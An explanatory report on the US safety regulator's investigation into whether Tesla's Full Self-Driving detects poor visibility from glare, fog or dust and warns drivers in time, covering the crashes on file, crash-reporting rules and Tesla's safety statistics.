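# NHTSA's engineering analysis of Tesla Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

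## The investigation and the system it examines

EA26002 is a safety investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that sets vehicle safety standards and oversees recalls. NHTSA opened it on March 18, 2026 and announced it the next day, Marquette reported in *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode* (2026). The agency is examining whether the software detects when glare, fog or airborne dust has left the car's cameras without a usable view, and whether it warns the driver in time. The investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to the agency's opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

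The investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles, most of the Teslas on US roads, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. It is an engineering analysis, the second and deeper stage of NHTSA's process, which the agency must complete before it can seek a recall. FSD relies on cameras alone because Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, so the car has no other type of sensor to fall back on when glare blinds a camera. In today's FSD cars, the driver is the backup. Tesla's newer Cybercab has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, and the company put a small number of them into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026, as NHTSA noted in *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

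*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 to answer eight of NHTSA's 24 requests for information. By early December 2026, NHTSA had not announced a recall or an end to the investigation.

### NHTSA and the Office of Defects Investigation

US manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve a model before it goes on sale. NHTSA buys cars from dealers and tests them against the standards, while its Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) looks for defects that emerge on the road. The law requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA of any safety-related defect that involves an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury, and to offer owners a free remedy. ODI investigates whether such a defect exists.

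Formal investigations are rare. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) puts ODI's staff at a little over 90. In 2019 the agency received 75,267 consumer complaints and oversaw 966 recalls, but needed only 88 formal investigations, often because manufacturers agreed to a recall after informal discussions. A formal investigation usually begins with a preliminary evaluation and moves to an engineering analysis if the evidence warrants more work. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives target times of eight months for a preliminary evaluation and 18 months for an engineering analysis. The preliminary evaluation of FSD in poor visibility, PE24031, took 17 months.

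Consumer complaints are one of ODI's main sources, but they did not contribute to the crash count in this investigation. ODI learned of the four crashes that prompted the preliminary evaluation through the Standing General Order, a 2021 order that requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving. By contrast, complaints to ODI supplied 44 of the 58 incidents in a separate investigation that NHTSA opened in October 2025 into FSD cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. One likely reason for the difference is that drivers easily notice when their car runs a red light, but have nothing to report when a camera loses its view for a few seconds unless the car hits something or they happen to notice the mistake.

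### Full Self-Driving and partial driving automation

FSD is an optional feature that steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets as well as highways. Its software uses camera images to detect the road, other vehicles, pedestrians, and traffic signals and signs, and then plots a path. Tesla first sold it as FSD Beta and renamed it FSD (Supervised) in 2024, and the investigation covers the system under both names.

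Despite its name, Full Self-Driving does not make a car self-driving in the engineering sense. SAE International, a standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5 in its J3016 standard. At Level 1, the car controls either steering or speed. At Level 2, it controls both, but a human driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to act at any moment. Level 3 is the first level at which the system monitors the road, so the driver may look away but must take over when alerted. Level 4 systems need no human fallback in the conditions they are designed for, and Level 5 systems need none anywhere.

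NHTSA and Tesla agree that FSD is a Level 2 system, also called partial driving automation. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), a letter to NHTSA's chief counsel, Tesla called FSD (Supervised) a "partial automation system". Tanya Topka (2025), the director of ODI, pointed out in an email to Tesla that its manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times. She wrote that operation without continuous monitoring is inconsistent with a Level 2 system.

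In a Level 2 car, the driver looks through the windshield, while the software works from camera images that the driver does not see in the same form. Low sun can wash out a camera image while a driver with sunglasses and a lowered visor still sees the car ahead. The car may still hold its lane and speed, giving the driver every reason to think the software is still tracking the traffic. The first sign of trouble may be that the car fails to brake, when the driver may have only a second or two left to react. An alert as soon as the image degrades would give the driver more time.

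NHTSA made a similar point about drivers in the crashes on file. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July 2 letter that Tesla was legally required to answer, the agency wrote that these drivers "may have been unaware" that they had encountered conditions that inhibited FSD's ability to detect hazards, or that they were responsible for intervening.

A late warning would matter much less if supervising drivers always watched the road, as they are supposed to do whether or not an alert sounds. Tesla stressed to ODI in an April 2024 briefing that it tells drivers to remain vigilant and in full control. This argument is stronger for fog than for glare, because a driver can see fog and decide not to trust the cameras in it, but cannot tell how badly a particular angle of sun has affected a particular camera. Even in fog, the driver would have to know how much fog the software can handle.

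### The opening documents of 2024 and 2026

ODI opened the preliminary evaluation on October 17, 2024, with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). The document that succeeded it has the same title.

| | Preliminary evaluation PE24031 | Engineering analysis EA26002 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening date | October 17, 2024 | March 18, 2026 |
| Starting point | Four crash reports under the Standing General Order | The preliminary evaluation |
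| Estimated vehicles | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Model S and Model X | 2016–2024 | 2016–2026 |
| Model 3 | 2017–2024 | 2017–2026 |
| Model Y | 2020–2024 | 2020–2026 |
| Cybertruck | 2023–2024 | 2023–2026 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Fatal crashes | 1 | 1 |
| Alleged defect | Engineering controls fail to react appropriately to reduced visibility | Degradation detection system fails to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately |

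The vehicle count grew by 793,752, or about a third. NHTSA added no models but extended the range for each by two model years, to 2026, which probably accounts for much of the growth, though the agency gives no breakdown. Some of the growth could also come from owners of older cars who started using FSD after October 2024, because the agency counts every Tesla in the United States that has *ever* had the software active. A car still counts if its owner tried FSD for a month and let the subscription lapse, so the 3.2 million total is a poor guide to how many people use FSD on a given day. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla which individual cars had an active subscription on June 1.

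The number of crashes rose from four to nine. Seven came from Standing General Order reports or the media, and two from Tesla. The total excludes six more recent incidents that ODI is assessing and that may be related. ODI suspects the total is too low. Tesla described gaps in its data and labeling that kept it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

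The later document covers more cars and more crashes, but it describes the possible defect more narrowly.

### How the alleged defect changed

In October 2024 ODI described the problem as a failure of FSD's "engineering controls to react appropriately" to reduced visibility. "Engineering controls" could cover almost anything Tesla had built into the car to handle poor visibility, from the image processing to a rule for slowing down. At that point ODI had four crash reports and had not yet seen Tesla's internal records on the problem.

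Three weeks later the agency used slightly different wording. *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), its first formal set of questions to Tesla in the case, defined the alleged defect as a failure of the system "to fully detect or respond appropriately to" reduced visibility. This definition added an explicit mention of detection and still included the car's response.

The March 2026 wording names one component of FSD, the degradation detection system, which is meant to recognize when visibility is too poor for the cameras and alert the driver. Tesla developed it while moving away from radar and sent it to cars by software update. The alleged defect is now that this system fails "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately." The paper that closed the preliminary evaluation on the same day, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026),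 uses the new wording but keeps the old count of 2,410,002 vehicles.

ODI did not explain why it rewrote the allegation, but its first-stage findings make the reason fairly clear. In the crashes it reviewed, the software either missed common conditions that had impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. These are separate faults with different possible causes. If the software never registers glare, for example, the problem is in recognition. If it registers the glare but gives the alert only half a second before the collision, recognition may be slow, or Tesla may have set the alert threshold too high.

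The new definition of the defect mentions the driver. In 2024 the driver appeared only in the supporting text, where ODI wanted to know whether FSD gave people enough information to judge when conditions exceeded its abilities. Now a car can have the alleged defect simply because it failed to inform the driver. NHTSA also intends to assess whether the alert leaves the driver "sufficient time to respond."

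The 2026 wording omits the car's own reaction, which the 2024 wording included. Suppose a car running FSD enters fog, and the software detects the fog and alerts the driver ten seconds before the car reaches a stopped truck. The car keeps its speed, the driver does nothing, and the car hits the truck. Under the 2024 wording, ODI could have treated the failure to slow down as the defect. Under the 2026 wording, the crash would seem to fall outside the allegation, because detection and warning both worked. If the car instead slowed down without alerting the driver, that might count as an appropriate reaction under the 2024 wording, but the missing warning would still be a failure under the 2026 wording.

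The alleged defect is that FSD fails to recognize when its view is poor and warn the driver in time, not that Tesla relies on cameras or that FSD detects objects poorly. If Tesla could show that FSD reliably recognizes a poor view and gives a timely warning, it would have answered the allegation as it now stands, even if the cameras saw no further into fog than before. ODI is still collecting evidence on the cameras and object detection, which bears on how serious a missed warning is. In its July 2026 letter, ODI asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and whether the car brakes or steers when it hands control back. ODI also reported that in the further crashes it found in Tesla's answers, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

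### What counts as reduced visibility

NHTSA's definition of poor visibility covers any condition that the car cannot clear and that keeps the partial automation system "from properly classifying objects or the pathway ahead." Its examples are airborne obscurants, such as fog or dust, and light sources. The agency used the same definition in November 2024 and July 2026.

NHTSA explains in a footnote that a car "may" clear "general rain" with its wipers and darkness with its headlights, so a wet road or a dark night does not meet the definition by itself. This limits comparisons with general statistics on driving at night or in the rain, most of which would describe conditions outside the definition. The footnote's wording leaves room for a downpour that the wipers cannot keep up with.

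NHTSA lists glare among the conditions at issue, but adds in the footnote that exposure compensation, an adjustment of how much light the camera records, may deal with light that shines into the sensor. Glare therefore seems to count when the adjustment fails. Tesla said in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera data, which it calls photon counting, eliminates the degradation from glare. If that were true of every car in the investigation, the definition would largely exclude glare. NHTSA has asked which cars have the feature and what tests Tesla ran.

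The definition also sets no distance. Weather services define fog by how far a person can see, whereas NHTSA asks whether the software can still classify what lies ahead. The same stretch of road at the same moment could therefore count as reduced visibility for one version of FSD and not for another. That suits an investigation of software, but it makes the condition hard to establish from outside. A police report can record fog or a low sun, but usually only Tesla's data will show whether the system could still classify the car ahead.

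For a crash to count, FSD must also have been engaged at some point within a set period before it. NHTSA set that period at 30 seconds in November 2024 and cut it to 15 in July 2026. The period allows the agency to include crashes in which the driver grabbed the wheel, or the software switched off, just before impact. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA also broadened the criteria to include reduced visibility identified only in an assessment after the crash, alongside conditions that the car detected or an owner alleged. Without that addition, the agency could have missed a crash in which the software did not detect glare and the owner made no complaint.

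The investigation covers only FSD Beta and FSD (Supervised), not Tesla's robotaxi software. NHTSA did ask Tesla in May 2025, during the preliminary evaluation, how the robotaxis planned for Austin would handle poor visibility (Sowetan, *US agency asks Tesla to answer questions on Texas robotaxi plan*, 2025).

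## The crashes in NHTSA's file

ODI has counted nine crashes and is still assessing six others. All but two of these have numbers in a database of crash reports that NHTSA publishes under the Standing General Order. Anyone can look up the reports, but Tesla withholds the text that would explain how each crash happened. Much more is known about the fatal crash, near Rimrock, Arizona, because a police statement, video footage and a lawsuit revealed details that the public report omits.

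### What triggers a report

NHTSA issued the Standing General Order (SGO) on June 29, 2021, and has amended it three times. The *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) took effect on August 12, 2021, and the *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) on May 15, 2023. The second amended order was in force when the Rimrock crash happened and when Tesla reported it. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), has applied since June 16, 2025, and runs until April 2028. NHTSA has asked for comments on extending and modifying the data collection. In reply, Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory incident reporting "essential to the agency's safety mandate."

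Under the current rules, a manufacturer must report a crash on a public road if a Level 2 system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag, or involved a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. The injured person need not have been in the Tesla, and an air bag in any of the vehicles counts. NHTSA also treats a failed attempt to switch the system on as engagement. If the only consequence of a crash is that a vehicle needs towing, the manufacturer must report it only for automated driving systems, which are Level 3 or above.

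These thresholds exclude many events that would help show how FSD performs in poor visibility. If a Tesla in fog fails to detect a slowing car and dents its bumper at 10 mph, Tesla does not have to report the crash unless someone goes to hospital or an air bag goes off. It also does not have to report a near miss in which FSD never detected the car ahead but the driver braked in time.

The company must report a crash within five calendar days of having "notice" of it. Under NHTSA's definition, notice can come from the car's data, a news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit, whether or not the company has verified the facts. The company must update a report when it receives materially different information. It does not have to seek out further information, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that accompanies the data.

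A published report gives the make, model and model year of the car, the month and place of the crash, the type of road, the weather, the car's speed and movement beforehand, and what it hit. It also has a field for the severity of any injury and a narrative in which the company describes the crash.

### What Tesla withholds

NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for only three fields: the narrative, the version of the driving system, and whether the car was within its operational design domain, the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. Tesla claims it for all three on virtually every report, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, by the electric-vehicle news site Electrek. By Electrek's count, Tesla has redacted 99.9% of its narratives, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Electrek is campaigning for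 Tesla to stop, but anyone can check the redactions in the public files.

Tesla made a similar argument about its answers in this investigation, which explain how FSD works in reduced visibility. It asked NHTSA to keep them confidential, arguing that their release would cause it "substantial competitive harm."

ODI can read the redacted text, because a company that claims confidentiality must still send NHTSA a complete copy. ODI probably identified the first four crashes in this case by reading narratives that the public cannot see.

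Each of the withheld fields would help everyone else. The narrative is where a report would most likely mention that the sun was shining straight into the cameras. The reports class both FSD and Autopilot, Tesla's more basic driver-assistance system, as Level 2, and the version field would show which one a car was running. The design-domain field would show whether Tesla considered FSD built to handle the fog or glare in question.

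The visible fields are a poor substitute for a redacted narrative. One example from outside this investigation is Tesla's entry for an April 2025 crash in Las Vegas, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. A 2026 Model Y going straight at 69 mph on a highway collided with a passenger car. The entry lists the weather as "Clear" and the injury severity as "Unknown," and the narrative is blacked out. A crash caused by sun glare could produce the same entries, because glare requires a fairly clear sky. Fog is more likely to show up in the weather field.

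Electrek has partly worked around the redactions by comparing the place and time in Tesla's reports with local news coverage of fatal crashes. By mid-October 2026 it had matched nine deaths that the press had reported with no mention of driver assistance. None of the nine is in ODI's count, which includes only one fatal crash, the one at Rimrock. The method relies on press coverage, so it is of little use for minor collisions, which make up most of ODI's file.

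### The nine crashes and the six under assessment

ODI's summaries of the case give report numbers and totals but not places, speeds or weather. In 2024, Notebookcheck, a technology site, listed the month, place and model for the first four crashes. Fortune (2024) reported from NHTSA's database that the Model Y at Rimrock was a 2021 car.

| Crash | Date | Car | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rimrock, Arizona | November 2023 | 2021 Model Y | Pedestrian killed |
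| Nipton, California | January 2024 (disputed) | Model 3 | Collision with a passenger car |
| Red Mills, Virginia | March 2024 | Model 3 | Collision with a passenger car |
| Collinsville, Ohio | May 2024 | Model 3 | Minor injury |
| Reports 13781-7964, 13781-8977 and 13781-9267 | Not in ODI's summaries | Not in ODI's summaries | No deaths, and at most one crash with an injury |
| Two crashes supplied by Tesla | Not in ODI's summaries | Not in ODI's summaries | No deaths or injuries |
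| Six crashes under assessment | "Recent" | Not in ODI's summaries | Not yet in ODI's totals |

The date of the Nipton crash is uncertain. Notebookcheck puts it in January 2024, but Engadget's *Tesla's FSD is under federal investigation after four reduced-visibility crashes* places all three Model 3 crashes between March and May.

When NHTSA opened the case, it attributed the poor visibility in the first four crashes to conditions "such as sun glare, fog, or airborne dust," but did not specify which condition was present in each crash. According to news reports, the condition at Rimrock was glare. In November 2024 and again in July 2026, ODI asked Tesla for the speed at impact, but ODI's summaries do not include the answers.

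The first four report numbers NHTSA listed are 13781-8004, 13781-7181, 13781-7381 and 13781-7767. If ODI listed the crashes by date, the first number belongs to Rimrock, the earliest of the four. That would also explain why it is the highest number, because Tesla reported Rimrock seven months after the crash.

Report 13781-7964, one of the later additions, has a lower number than one of the original four. If the numbers do rise with the filing date, it was probably already in the database when ODI opened the case in October 2024, but ODI did not include it then. ODI may have needed Tesla's answers, or a closer reading, to see that poor visibility played a part in that crash. Even investigators with access to the full narrative may not be able to recognize such a crash from the report alone.

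NHTSA learned of the two crashes without report numbers from Tesla. Neither involved injuries, so the simplest explanation for their absence from the database is that they fell below the reporting thresholds. Tesla may also have reported them late or not at all, and in August 2025 NHTSA (2025) opened a separate review of delays in the company's crash reporting.

The six crashes under assessment have numbers from 13781-11937 to 13781-13788. Since the August 2025 review cites Tesla reports with numbers around 11,000, Tesla probably filed these six between mid-2025 and March 2026. They could be more useful than the older crashes because ODI could use a recent crash in glare to test Tesla's April 2025 statement about photon counting, if the car had the feature. The public cannot run the same test because the software version is among the fields Tesla withholds.

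### Counting the injured

News reports in March 2026 differed on the casualties in the nine crashes. Just Auto, citing Reuters, reported one fatal crash and two injury crashes. Marquette reported one death and two injuries, while Electrek reported one death and one injury.

The figures from Just Auto, Electrek and Marquette each match part of the same NHTSA table, which lists two "injury incidents," one injury, one "fatality incident" and one death. Just Auto's figures match the rows for incidents, and Electrek's match the rows for people. Marquette's two injuries match the number of injury incidents rather than the number of people hurt.

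The table's injury count is odd, since two crashes that each injured somebody should add up to at least two injuries. ODI may have counted the Rimrock crash as both a fatal crash and an injury crash, in which case the casualties are still Story and the person hurt at Collinsville, as in 2024. Or ODI may have added a second injury crash and forgotten to raise the number of people injured.

ODI's past practice suggests a clerical error. Its October 2024 table had one injury incident, which NHTSA described as additional to the fatal Rimrock crash, so it was not counting Rimrock twice then. NHTSA also does not seem to have routinely counted fatal crashes as injury crashes in its earlier Autopilot investigation, since one column of the table that closed that case listed two fatal crashes but only one injury crash.

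The exact number of injuries is unclear, but the nine crashes killed one person and injured at least one other. Six or seven of the nine involved no reported injury.

### The crash near Rimrock

On the afternoon of November 27, 2023, two vehicles collided on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, about 100 miles north of Phoenix, and blocked the left lane. Blinding sun glare caused that first collision, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*, which carries Bloomberg's reporting. A Toyota 4Runner stopped, and two people got out to help direct traffic. One was Johna Story, a 71-year-old woman from Mesa.

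Just after 5 p.m., a red Model Y hit the 4Runner and Story, who died at the scene. KQED reported this sequence from a statement by the Arizona Department of Public Safety. The Model Y was using FSD, then called FSD Beta. Bloomberg described Story's death as the first known pedestrian fatality linked to Tesla's automation technology.

Bloomberg reconstructed the crash from videos and photographs it obtained through public-records requests. It had released footage of the moments before the impact by early June 2025, when Axios (2025) drew attention to it. Carscoops reported that direct sunlight obscures the road ahead in the car's own video. Futurism described the Model Y racing into the sunset and then veering left as a man tried to wave it down. Transport Topics says the car hit Story "at high speed" but gives no figure.

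Either the software or the driver swerved in reaction to something at the last moment, but investigators cannot tell which from the video alone. They cannot tell from the SGO report either, because a crash is reportable if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. They need the car's logs to find out who was steering. ODI has asked Tesla for logs and video from every crash that meets its definition.

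Arizona police date the crash to November 27, but NHTSA dates it to November 28. The difference is probably due to time zones. Electrek matched Tesla's reports to news stories and found that the reports use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) for incident times. Arizona is seven hours behind UTC, so the crash, which happened just after 5 p.m. on November 27 local time, would be logged just after midnight on November 28. NHTSA has not confirmed this explanation.

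Tesla filed its report on June 27, 2024, seven months after the crash. The delay alone does not prove a violation, because the deadline runs from when the company learned of a reportable crash, and that date is not in NHTSA's case documents. ODI could not have learned of the crash from the SGO database until Tesla filed. On June 28, Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection system. ODI opened the preliminary evaluation less than four months later.

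Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver. In 2026 her lawyer, Dustin Birch, told Bloomberg that the case had recently settled and that his client was "happy to put this behind her." The terms are confidential. No jury will now decide how to divide responsibility between the software and the driver, and any evidence the two sides exchanged will not come out at a trial. NHTSA can still demand the same evidence from Tesla.

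### What ODI found about the warnings

ODI's two findings about how FSD behaved cover different groups of crashes.

NHTSA found that in "the crashes that ODI has reviewed," FSD missed the poor conditions and/or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. ODI does not list these crashes, but they are presumably the ones it has counted, including Rimrock. Because ODI joined the two failures with "and/or," readers cannot tell from its summary how many cars gave a very late alert and how many gave none.

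The finding that FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead, or never detected it, applies only to the additional crashes that ODI found while reading Tesla's answers.

ODI does not say how many additional crashes it found. They probably include the two that its table attributes to Tesla, but they could also include some of the crashes with SGO numbers. So it would be wrong to say that FSD failed to track a vehicle ahead in all nine crashes. ODI has not published a finding on whether FSD detected the stopped 4Runner, or Story, at Rimrock.

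"Immediately before" is also vague. An alert two seconds before impact might give an attentive driver time to start braking, but one half a second before would be practically useless. ODI asked Tesla in November 2024 for the time between the last visibility alert and each crash, so it may already have unpublished figures. It asked again in July 2026 and also requested recreations of what the car's screen would have shown before and during the crash.

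In both letters, NHTSA asks Tesla to sort the alerts into those that appeared on the screen, those that also made a sound, and those that were "non-driver facing." The last category would show whether a car had detected a poor view without warning the driver, which could help separate failures to detect from failures to warn.

### How far the crashes can take the case

A well-documented crash can show that FSD can fail in a particular way. If a car's video is washed out and its logs contain no alert, FSD can miss glare, even if it rarely does. The first four crashes happened in four states and involved two models, so a problem with a single car or stretch of road is unlikely to explain them all.

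Tesla's own analysis supports the idea that detection played a part in some of the crashes. According to NHTSA, Tesla found that its later update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Newsday reported this as Tesla saying that the update would have prevented the three crashes, which is a much stronger claim.

The crashes cannot show how often FSD fails, because the file omits two large groups of drives. In the first group, FSD met glare or fog and warned the driver in time, so omitting these drives makes FSD look worse than it is. In the second, FSD missed the glare or fog, but the driver noticed a hazard and braked, or nothing was in the way. Omitting those drives makes FSD look better than it is. Nobody can tell from nine crashes which group is larger, and the number of crashes is also uncertain because of gaps in Tesla's reporting.

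The file also cannot show whether radar would have helped. That would require a comparison, such as a car with working radar making the same approach in the same light. The Rimrock car does not provide one. As a 2021 Model Y, it may or may not have been built with a radar unit, but FSD relies on cameras alone, so the unit would apparently have made no difference to what the software detected.

It is also hard to know whether an attentive driver would have avoided the collision. At Rimrock, glare had already caused one crash at the same place, so a person looking straight ahead might not have seen the stopped vehicles either. But a driver who could not see would have had good reason to slow down, and an early alert might have prompted them to. To judge this, ODI would need to know where the driver was looking and how much of the road a person could see from that seat. In its July 2026 letter,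 ODI asks Tesla for any data on driver engagement in each crash, which could show where the driver was looking but not how much of the road was visible.

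## What crash rates can and cannot show

NHTSA would need to divide crashes by miles driven to find out how often FSD fails. Tesla publishes such rates, and by its count cars on FSD travel much farther between serious crashes than cars people drive themselves. These rates average over all driving conditions, and Tesla gives no separate rate for glare, fog or dust.

### Tesla's published figures

In February 2026, Tesla counted 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles on FSD, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). Tesla compares that rate with three others.

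| Type of driving | Miles per major collision | FSD's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| FSD (Supervised) | 5.3 million | – |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million | 2.4 times |
| Teslas driven manually, without active safety features | 855,000 | 6.2 times |
| US average | 660,000 | 8 times |

Active safety features include automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. The Teslas without them are mainly early Model S and Model X cars.

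By July, the FSD figure had risen slightly to 5.5 million miles, according to *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The figure for manual driving with active safety features was still 2.2 million. For minor collisions, the figures were 1.6 million miles for FSD and 717,000 for manual driving. In November, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), in the newsletter Motorhead, reported that Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers.

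In *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in automated vehicle safety, examined how Tesla compiles its crash figures. A major collision in these figures is broadly one in which an air bag or another single-use safety device deploys. The cars report these events automatically, and Tesla includes them regardless of who was at fault. It attributes a collision to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact.

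With 830 collisions, chance makes the crash rate uncertain by only about 7% in either direction. The dispute is about which crashes and miles Tesla counts, and what it compares them with.

### The US average as a yardstick

Much of the eightfold advantage over the US average comes from factors other than FSD. Teslas without active safety features travel 1.3 times as far between major collisions as the average US vehicle, although the vehicles are of roughly similar age. Koopman noticed the same gap in Tesla's November 2025 figures for non-highway driving and suggested that Tesla's drivers, roads or crash reporting might differ from the national norm. Teslas with active safety features travel 2.6 times as far as those without. The remaining factor of 2.4 is the difference between FSD and manual driving in fairly modern Teslas.

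Vehicle age is one of four objections that Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised in a June 16, 2026 letter to NHTSA (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Drawing on a Reuters investigation, they wrote that Tesla compares its cars with a much older US fleet that lacks many modern safety features. They also objected to the five-second rule, gaps in the data that cars send after a crash, and Tesla's comparison of different kinds of crash.

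That mismatch arises because no federal database counts crashes the way Tesla does. Tesla estimates the US average by dividing national mileage by the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. A car can need a tow without its air bags deploying, so the national figure includes some crashes that Tesla would leave out of its own count. The senators wrote that Tesla could have used a federal category for air bag deployments instead.

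Tesla answered part of this criticism before the letter, when it explained its method. It chose the towing data because a broader federal database consists mostly of crashes that damage only property, and another covers only deaths. It also pointed out a possible bias in the other direction. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, and any crashes missing from the national figure make ordinary drivers look safer than they are.

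Tesla's main defense is that the US average is secondary and that the comparison with manually driven Teslas is "the most direct and statistically valid" one, because both groups use the same vehicles and data systems. This comparison removes the mismatch between counting crashes by air bag deployment and counting them by whether a vehicle was towed. It also weakens the objection that a violent crash can destroy the equipment that would report it. Such crashes would be missing from both groups, so they would distort the comparison only if one group lost a larger share of its crashes this way.

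### FSD and manual driving in the same fleet

Even when a comparison includes only Teslas, FSD and manual driving occur on different mixes of roads. According to Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard the company prepared to support approval in Europe, highways accounted for 63% of FSD miles in North America in 2025 but only 46% of manual miles in cars with active safety features. Serious crashes are rarer per mile on highways, and Koopman calculated from Tesla's figures that the rate on other roads was about three times as high.

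At that ratio, the difference in road mix would by itself lower FSD's crash rate by about 17%. Allowing for it would reduce FSD's advantage over manual driving from 2.4 times to about 2, so road mix explains only part of the lead. Tesla's dashboard supports this with separate figures for each type of road. FSD's rate of major collisions was 69% lower than manual driving's on arterial roads, 50% lower on urban collector roads and 40% lower on local streets.

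The cars in the two groups also differ. The dashboard's FSD figures cover only cars with Hardware 4, Tesla's newer computer and cameras, while the manual group appears to include older Teslas. Koopman points out that owners who pay for FSD may also drive differently from those who do not.

The largest gap for this investigation is that Tesla's fleet studies do not control for weather, lighting, time of day or traffic density, as Tesla states in the dashboard. Tesla acknowledges that these factors could influence when drivers choose FSD, and tells readers to treat the results as associations, not proof of cause.

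Koopman argues that FSD gets the easier miles. He cites reports that the system turns off in sun glare, leaving the driver to handle conditions that are dangerous for people too. Under the five-second rule, if a driver takes over in glare and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla does not attribute the crash to FSD. NHTSA would include the same crash in this investigation, which uses a 15-second period, and Tesla might have to report it under the Standing General Order, which uses 30 seconds.

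A low overall crash rate could also hide a serious problem in poor visibility. Suppose 1% of FSD miles are in glare, fog or dust, and the crash rate in those miles is ten times the rate elsewhere. The overall rate would be only 9% higher than if poor visibility made no difference, and FSD would still look more than twice as safe as manual driving.

FSD's crash rate measures the combined performance of the software and the driver supervising it. When a driver notices that the car has missed a vehicle ahead and brakes in time, Tesla still records the distance as crash-free driving on FSD. The rate can therefore be low even if the degradation detection system often gives no warning, as long as drivers usually catch the software's mistakes themselves.

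One study in Tesla's dashboard separates results by weather and time of day, with categories that include clear weather, rain, day, night and twilight. For the study, Tesla ran more than 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six European cities and reported no safety-critical events. Ordinary rain and darkness fall outside NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility.

### Missing crashes and the audit of late reports

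ODI's count of nine crashes is the only official one specific to poor visibility, but it may omit others because of gaps in Tesla's data and labeling. NHTSA does not estimate how many crashes are missing, so nobody can scale up the count to correct for them.

On August 19, 2025, ODI opened a separate inquiry into the reports that Tesla files under the Standing General Order. The inquiry is an audit query, NHTSA's standard process for checking compliance with legal requirements. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) describes "numerous" Tesla reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. The rules at the time required most of these reports within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla submitted many of the late reports in a single batch and the rest gradually.

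Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection problem that it said it had fixed. The audit, AQ25002, is meant to establish the cause and extent of the delays, whether any reports are still outstanding, and whether the ones Tesla filed are complete.

NHTSA's opening document lists more than 120 reports. One of them, 13781-7181, covers one of the four crashes that prompted the visibility investigation. Tesla's late report on the Rimrock crash is not on the list.

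On October 10, 2025, NHTSA (2025) asked Tesla for a chronology of system outages since August 2021 and for details of a possible fault in the modules that cars use to communicate. The agency understood that some of Tesla's data sources had not been identifying crashes as intended and that Tesla had begun reviewing older data, and it asked whether that review was finished. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which Tesla blamed on a drunk driver, according to a headline in The Independent that NHTSA cited.

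Tesla's answers were due on November 21, 2025. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have published them or announced an outcome, so the audit is not yet evidence that the crash database is complete.

The labeling problem that Tesla described in the visibility investigation may be separate from the problem in the audit, which concerns crashes that Tesla reported late or not at all. The labeling problem could affect even a crash that Tesla knew about, if its records did not reliably show that FSD was engaged. NHTSA has not said whether the two problems have a common cause.

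### The missing miles

A crash rate for poor visibility would also require the number of miles that cars drove on FSD in those conditions. Nobody outside Tesla has that figure, and Tesla may not have it either. The company says it cannot currently break down its fleet-wide data directly by every condition that may affect crash risk, and it lists weather and lighting among the factors its studies leave out.

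In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked for monthly mileage totals since July 1, 2024, for each vehicle model and driving mode, including FSD, Autopilot and manual driving. It did not ask for miles driven in poor visibility to be listed separately, so the totals would not be enough to calculate a crash rate for those conditions.

The mileage data also begin in July 2024, after the first four of the nine crashes. A fifth, report 13781-7964, probably happened before then too, judging by its low report number. Dividing all nine crashes by this mileage would therefore overstate the rate.

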